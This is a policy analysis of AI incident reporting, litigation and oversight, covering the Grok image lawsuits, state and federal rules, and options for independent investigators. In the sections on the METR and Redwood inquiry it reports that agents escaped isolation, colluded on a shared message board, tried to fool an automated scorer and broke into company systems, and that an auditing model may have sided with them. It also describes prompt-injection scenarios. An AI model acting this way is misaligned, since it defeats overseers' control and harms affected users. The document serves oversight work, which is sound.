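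A victim's chances may depend on where she sues. A New York judge refused to halt the transfer of one woman's suit to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026). In a separate privacy case, a California judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give users reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms that sent disputes to Texas (Law360, *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*).

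Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing xAI, accusing it of misusing her private information and breaching data-protection law, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). She argues that xAI is responsible for how it designed, trained and instructed Grok, as well as for the images Grok published.

Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November under consumer-protection laws. Both allege that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was unlawful in itself. The states want court orders to stop the violations, the return of any gains, and penalties of up to $25,000 per wilful violation in Oregon and $2,500 in Virginia. Virginia also seeks restitution for consumers. It is unclear how much money would reach the people in the images, some of whom may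 never have been customers. Both cases were unresolved on 2 December.

Minnesota went further and banned the technology. Under a law from May 2026, the state can fine companies that enable users to make AI-generated nude images of real people, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). xAI sued to block the law, and on 4 September a judge let Minnesota enforce it while the case continues. Gizmodo noted that the judge has yet to decide whether the law is constitutional. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) sympathises with the law's aim but argues that its wording is too broad.

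### The 48-hour removal rule

The federal Take It Down Act now gives victims in the US a faster way to get nonconsensual intimate images removed. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. These requirements took effect four months after the worst of the Grok episode.

The act would not have covered everything that happened in January. It concerns nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so an image of a woman in a bikini would usually fall outside it, even if she found the image humiliating. The duty to remove identical copies may not cover slightly altered ones. The removal rule applies to platforms that host images and does not require developers of image models to prevent new ones. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule, and a victim cannot sue a platform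 under the act for missing the deadline.

Forty-eight hours is still much better than the weeks that Al-Khatahtbeh describes. The victim can also easily check whether the deadline was met, since she knows when she made her request and can see whether the image is still there.

### Appeals for people locked out

OpenAI and Anthropic let users appeal against a ban through an online form. Anthropic has also published totals of bans, appeals and successful appeals. In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms stronger rights, including reasons for a suspension, an internal complaints system and access to an independent dispute body. These rights cover an account on X, but it is less clear whether they cover a chatbot that doesn't publish what its users write.

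Published totals can make a system look more accurate than it is. In an invented example, a provider bans 100,000 accounts, 5,000 users appeal and 500 win. The provider could say that it reversed only 0.5% of its bans. If it then checked a random sample of the 95,000 bans that nobody appealed and found that 3% were mistakes, about 2,850 more users would have been wrongly banned, nearly six for every one who won an appeal.

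A detailed explanation of a ban would show real attackers what to change, but a provider could name the rule it thinks the user broke without revealing how it noticed. It could also have someone who was not involved in the ban review the appeal by a set date, which matters to a scientist with a grant deadline at least as much as the final decision. In the meantime, the provider could let users download their own files.

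### Turning complaints into safety evidence

Testers can learn from complaints about harms they never thought to look for, but only if somebody records the complaints properly. A useful record includes the date, the product and version, what happened, how severe the harm was and the suspected cause. Staff then check what they can and group complaints about the same event. Testers turn confirmed complaints into new tests, which they rerun after each repair.

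Investigators may be unable to act on a complaint that lacks details. Oregon says in its lawsuit that xAI has sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US national tip line since 2025, and that fewer than 13,500 were actionable at first because the rest lacked information investigators needed.

Raw counts are also hard to interpret. Together, xAI and X sent the tip line 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026. Oregon treats the rise as evidence of weak safeguards. Better detection would also increase reports, although the timing makes a real increase in abuse very likely.

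The people who complain are not typical of the people harmed. Victims have to notice the harm, know whom to tell and feel safe telling them. Several of the named plaintiffs in the Grok cases are public figures, while other women would sue only under pseudonyms. Here is an invented example of how this can mislead a developer:

| Harm | People affected | Share who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
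| An assistant secretly forwards mail to a stranger | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| A filter locks out an honest user | 200 | 60% | 120 |

A developer that ranked problems by number of complaints would fix the filter first, although the hijacked assistant has harmed five times as many people. Complaints can reveal that a problem exists, but they are a poor measure of its size. To estimate the size, the developer needs a random sample, like the one used for the Grok estimate, or a survey that also reaches people who never complained.

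### Suing to prevent harm

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop companies from developing more advanced AI before it does greater harm. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed jointly with Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business.

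The groups argue that the companies are breaking California's law against unfair business practices. They cite the Hugging Face break-in, the false tip to the Philadelphia police and executives' warnings about catastrophe. They want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from researching such systems on their own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). No defendant had responded by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

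The suit faces serious obstacles. Under California's law, private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, which is difficult when the main harm is in the future. A judge may also think the legislature should decide whether to halt a whole technology. Many of the incidents the groups cite are control incidents, which provide little evidence about harm from attackers. Even a complete victory would not compensate anyone, because the groups are asking only for a court order.

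### Insurance and compensation funds

A court award is worth little if the company cannot pay it. In a statement quoted in the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to insure the risk. Insurers can more easily cover smaller, more frequent losses, such as break-ins at individual companies, because past claims help them set a price.

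SpaceX had reserved $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025, some of which could stem from complaints about Grok, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. The reserve is an accounting estimate, and victims cannot apply to it for payment.

A compensation fund could help people who have nobody to sue, such as those harmed by an anonymous attacker using an altered open-weight model. The EU directive lets member states use or create such schemes, preferably funded without public money, for victims of defective products when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. A levy on developers could pay for this. But a scheme that covered only the types of damage listed in the directive would not cover the pensioner, because she lost only her savings.

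## Who receives reports, investigates and enforces

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a shared document, and a popular email assistant starts sending people's files to a stranger. A victim in California complains to the state government, the developer notifies the EU's AI Office, and a student who has found the same weakness writes to the developer. The attack may still continue for months unless someone connects these reports, finds out what failed and makes sure the developer fixes it.

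Overseeing language models after release requires six jobs. Intake means receiving reports, and triage means deciding which are genuine, urgent or related. An independent investigation establishes what happened without relying on the company's account. Verification checks a company's claims about its safeguards, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The last two jobs are sharing the lessons with other developers and likely targets, and enforcing the law through orders, fines or lawsuits.

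### Who does each job today

| Job | Who does it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU AI Office; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | A mandatory federal channel in the US |
| Triage | The same offices, each for its own reports | Anyone with a duty to compare reports across borders |
| Independent investigation | Mostly outsiders whom the company invites | A specialist body that needs no invitation |
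| Verification | Government testers in the UK and US, private evaluators, the AI Office | A legal right of access for US testers |
| Sharing lessons | Companies, when they choose to | A duty to share |
| Enforcement | State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the European Commission | A federal AI safety law to enforce |

The AI Office comes closest to filling all these roles. It receives incident reports and can demand documents and access to models, and the Commission can impose fines. But the office depends on companies to tell it what happened. According to Herbosch, OpenAI has not said whether it told the office about its agent's breach of the Australian health portal.

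In California, the Office of Emergency Services reads the incident reports, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties. New York's RAISE Act created an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents.

The US government has testers but has given them little money or protection. They work at the centre that tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute, and has no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. It has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics worry that officials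 could tone down its findings to please the industry.

The White House relies mainly on voluntary commitments. In June, President Trump signed an order that asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order also told agencies to set up a clearinghouse for information about vulnerabilities. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell how much passing the tests means.

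The president's Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, has since obtained voluntary commitments from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

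### Enforcement so far

Most known enforcement consists of investigations. California's attorney general has announced one into the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mission Local. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the same incident, and other states have asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

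The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law, according to CBS News. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive practices, so it could act against a company that advertised a safeguard it knew to be broken. It would have a harder case if the company had weak safeguards but made no claims about them.

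None of this tells the public whether companies obey SB 53. The answer depends on which duty one asks about:

| Duty under SB 53 | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework and model reports | Anyone |
| Follow the framework | The company, unless an employee speaks up or the attorney general investigates |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | The Office of Emergency Services |
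| Report critical safety incidents | The office can count the reports it gets, but not those it should have got |

The public can therefore check developers' paperwork but not whether they do what it describes. California's first yearly summary, due from January, will help only a little, because a low total of reported incidents would not show that developers had complied. One remedy that would take little work is to require each large developer to sign a yearly list of the incidents it considered reporting but did not, with its reasons. If an unreported incident later came to light, the attorney general could check whether it was on the list.

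The record of reporting rules so far is not encouraging. GovAI notes that the public learned of this year's incidents from researchers, government testers, hacked companies and the AI companies themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had such rules.

### The METR and Redwood inquiry

The most thorough outside investigation of an AI incident so far took place because OpenAI agreed to it. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control them, examined the Hugging Face break-in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out their terms unusually openly:

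| | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits |
| Events covered | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July onwards |
| Evidence | About 1,300 agent transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries and talks with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's model |
| Publication | They could describe the terms; OpenAI could remove anything else that was not already public |
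| Out of scope | Safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs |

The access was valuable because the transcripts included the agents' private reasoning, which outsiders almost never see. Wijk and colleagues used them to establish that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from each other, had found a shared message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also found that many joined because their tasks could not be completed as instructed and they hoped to find clues about how to fool the automated scorer.

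OpenAI's choice of evidence affected what the team could learn. At first, the team worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The team had planned to spend only two days on site, and says it significantly expanded and revised its report after each return visit.

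The limits on scope mattered even more. According to Axios's account of OpenAI's technical report, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. The alert fell within the 18 days that Wijk and colleagues could study, but they could not assess how OpenAI had responded to it. The 18 days did not include 19 July, when agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets.

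To its credit, OpenAI published these embarrassing facts itself. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. But Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job. Readers who want to know why OpenAI missed the warnings must still rely mainly on OpenAI and a firm it engaged.

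Three people could not read all of the more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues caught it making errors and siding with the agents too readily, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

### What an independent investigator needs

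The inquiry suggests four conditions for independence: access, secure funding, freedom to publish and the power to compel.

Investigators must have the right to choose which evidence they examine and to follow it past the agreed dates. METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse those models' training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model in the attack. When an attack causes harm, an investigator would also need the attacker's conversations and the filter settings from that day, since the model may resist the attack in a later test only because its filters have improved.

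An investigator's income should not depend on pleasing the company under investigation. Working without a fee avoids this in a single case, but METR has already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. A nonprofit cannot investigate them all for free, especially if the company it is investigating donates the computing power.

Investigators' freedom to publish protects people outside the investigation. Wijk and colleagues could not stop OpenAI from removing material, so they stated at the top of their report whether anything important to their conclusions had been removed without explanation. Other investigators should do the same. A public body can also lose the freedom to publish, as CAISSI's silence shows.

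An investigator who cannot compel companies to cooperate can examine only those that agree to it. OpenAI gave outsiders access after a widely reported scandal, but a company with more to hide, or one whose incident had not yet become public, could refuse.

| | Access | Who pays | Free to publish | Can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Deep but narrow | Nobody, apart from OpenAI's free computing | Subject to OpenAI's redactions | No |
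| CAISSI | By agreement | US government | Has stopped publishing | No |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Unredacted documents | The developer | The developer sends the state a redacted copy | No |
| State attorneys general | Whatever a subpoena reaches | The state | Mostly through court filings | Yes |
| EU AI Office | Documents and models | The EU | Limited by confidentiality rules | Yes |

Nobody meets all four conditions. Attorneys general have the power but probably lack the staff to make sense of a million messages between AI agents. METR has the skills but can investigate only when invited. The quickest improvement would be for an attorney general to obtain the evidence and hire people like METR's to analyse it.

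### What older safety systems show

Three older systems faced similar problems, and each has a record that can be checked.

#### Aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction, and 92 people died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had almost made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's pilots.

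Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report such near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes their names. NASA cannot punish anyone, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The system now receives more than 100,000 reports a year.

A different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can compel evidence, but it cannot fine anyone or write rules, and people suing for damages cannot use its reports as evidence. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, which left it free to criticise the regulator.

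Large US airlines then went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person. Better aircraft and training deserve much of the credit, so nobody can say how much reporting contributed. The run ended when a military helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of more than 15,000 earlier cases, over about three years, in which helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there, but nobody had acted on those records.

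AI regulators could copy the separation of roles, because a developer will be more candid with an office that cannot fine it, provided that another body still can. Regulators could also copy the investigator that can issue subpoenas but not fines.

Aviation's incentives do not transfer as well to language models. A pilot who reports a near miss is protecting her own life, whereas a developer that reports a jailbreak mostly protects other people. Air accident investigators can also take a year or two because the same type of aircraft will still be flying when they finish, but a developer may replace its model several times in that period. When a crash turns out to be a crime, the FBI can take over the investigation from the safety board. Almost every serious case of harm caused by an attack involves a suspected crime, so police and safety investigators would often want the same logs and should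 agree in advance to share copies.

#### Medicines

Drug companies must report serious side effects to regulators, but in the US, reporting is mostly voluntary for doctors and patients. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported.

A reporting system that misses many cases can still catch a distinctive problem. In 1999, US officials suspended use of a new rotavirus vaccine within a year of its approval, after just 15 reports of a rare bowel blockage in babies. Reports are much worse at revealing an increase in something common. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but many people who had never taken it also had heart attacks, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 only after a randomised trial showed the increased risk.

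Attacks also differ in how easily people notice them. An assistant that suddenly mails someone's files to a stranger is like the bowel blockage, because people notice and wonder why. A jailbroken chatbot that makes romance scams slightly more successful is like Vioxx, because only a comparison of similar groups could reveal its effect. Harm from AI is also harder to track than harm from medicines. Scam victims rarely know which model wrote the messages they received, whereas patients know which pill they took. Outsiders also have little idea how many conversations of a given kind a model has, though a drug regulator can estimate how many people take a drug.

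Under-reporting is also a reason to pool reports. Suppose the same flaw harms 50 people and each has a 6% chance of reporting it. An office that received every report would have a 95% chance of getting at least one and a 58% chance of getting three or more, which might be enough for its staff to suspect a pattern. If the reports went at random to three offices that didn't share them, the chance that any office received three or more would be about 22%. California, New York and Illinois are about to create something close to that arrangement. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a central federal hub where intelligence agencies, government testers and defenders would share information about AI risks. State offices should also be able to contribute to it.

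#### Software

The best evidence that publication deadlines speed up software repairs comes from Google's Project Zero, which gives companies the usual 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Project Zero reported that the average repair time fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 days in 2021. The companies were mostly large and knew that Project Zero would publish on schedule, so a small developer given a deadline by an unknown student might move more slowly.

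Software security's deadlines would transfer well to AI, especially for prompt injection, and so would common identification numbers like those in the CVE catalogue. But the field has no investigator to offer. It has good arrangements for fixing a flaw but mostly leaves the company to determine how the flaw got there and who ignored the warnings.

### Rival designs for AI

#### Trust but verify

Under California's SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and public bodies check what they say. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, defends this as a way to act under uncertainty. Detailed rules written now may be wrong within a year, but people may get hurt if legislators wait for certainty. A law that produces evidence about the risks can help them write better rules later. The report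 accepts that SB 53 is only a first step and that California must strengthen its ability to evaluate models and get enough information about serious incidents.

The case for flexibility is good, but California has trusted companies much more than it has checked what they say. In 2024, its governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required yearly outside audits. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 and have since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

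Few people understand language models well enough to regulate them, and the companies want to hire the same people. The report discloses that one of its contributors has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to California's Office of Emergency Services. A rule barring investigators from working for a company within a year or two of examining it would help, though it would also make investigators harder to recruit.

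#### Resident federal examiners

An unsigned proposal from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would put federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. Government agencies would first publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, like the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set safeguards for each level. The examiners would have full access to models and buildings to test whether the safeguards matched the risk. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks in military AI could face penalties and liability.

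Resident examiners would have seen the message board at OpenAI in time to ask why the tests were still running. The usual worry is that examiners who work alongside a company start to see things its way. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation addresses this in an example about an invented company, Unicorn, by adding a separate federal team that tests for the same type of risk at every developer. Unicorn gives notice 45 days before it uses a new model internally, and by then its resident examiners have known about the model for months.

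Examiners also need the power to make a company act on their findings. Silicon Valley Bank had federal supervisors, but it failed in 2023 with 31 of their warnings unresolved. The government would also have to hire far more experts than CAISI can currently afford. The November proposal limits examiners to national security, so they would check whether models help people with weapons and hacking, but probably not with romance scams or fake sexual images.

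#### Licensed private auditors

Private auditors could start sooner and might pay enough to attract experts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills, two of which depend on independent verification organisations: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to have a licence to release an advanced model, and the revised FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards. The third, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside companies. It has sponsors from both parties, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

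An auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. There is good evidence on how to reduce that problem. In a field experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan had some auditors assigned to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. Measuring pollution is easier than judging a jailbreak, but the auditors' incentives are much the same. Neither the White House commitments nor the Illinois law uses this arrangement.

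In its August plan, ARI (2026) proposes starting with binding government standards and government examiners, and adding accredited private verifiers only once there is a market that can resist capture by the companies. That order makes sense, because without an agreed standard an auditor can only check whether a company kept its own promises.

#### Lighter or purely federal rules

Others think that governments should regulate how people use AI and leave its development largely alone. Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, that rules on domestic uses are already under way and broadly feasible, while structural constraints weaken governments' usual tools for controlling development at the global frontier. This argument is partly persuasive for attacks, because laws against fraud and hacking apply whichever model a criminal uses, including a foreign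 open-weight one. But police usually act after somebody has been harmed, and only the company that runs a closed model can strengthen its filters.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, makes the related argument that a federal law should replace state laws, because experience with other technologies shows that a patchwork is costly and confusing. The complaint is reasonable, since a developer may soon have to describe one attack to four authorities, with different definitions and deadlines, while its engineers are still trying to stop it.

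The replacement for the state laws matters more than their number. A Senate draft from September would override them but give Washington the power to block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on developers, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That might be a fair trade, but replacing the state laws with the current voluntary promises would not be, because it would remove the only mandatory incident reports in the country. The administration has already set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws it considers "onerous", according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), a coalition asks Congress to set a minimum and let states go further. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would all leave stronger state laws in place.

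These designs are easier to combine than their supporters suggest. The federal government could run a single intake office with one form and copy every report to the states concerned. Resident examiners could watch the few companies with the most dangerous models, and assigned auditors could check the rest. Attorneys general would keep the power to sue. The investigator should be separate from all of these bodies, because it may need to find out why an examiner or auditor missed something.

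### Models and agents below the thresholds

All the US designs focus on the largest developers, but attackers can choose smaller models. In June, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated a computer worm that used publicly available models, running locally, to adapt its strategy as it spread from device to device. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) considers this more worrying than the Hugging Face break-in. Developers cannot see how people use models that run locally, so a law that relies on developers to report incidents will miss many attacks.

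The amount of computation used to train a model is also a poor guide to what an agent can do. Matias and Zhang point out that by early 2026 people had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools, many for finance and business. A model with access to a business's payroll system may be more dangerous to that business than a more capable model that can only chat. Matias and Zhang propose judging risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, and collecting reports from everyone in the supply chain, including the businesses that deploy models.

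The drawback is that a rule for every business with an agent would cover many thousands of businesses, most of which have no safety staff, whereas a rule for frontier developers covers only a few companies. New York could begin with agents that can move money or change medical records, whatever model they run on. A clinic would then send DIGIT a short report if its assistant altered a patient's prescription after reading a malicious email, and DIGIT could ask other clinics using the same product whether they had seen anything similar.
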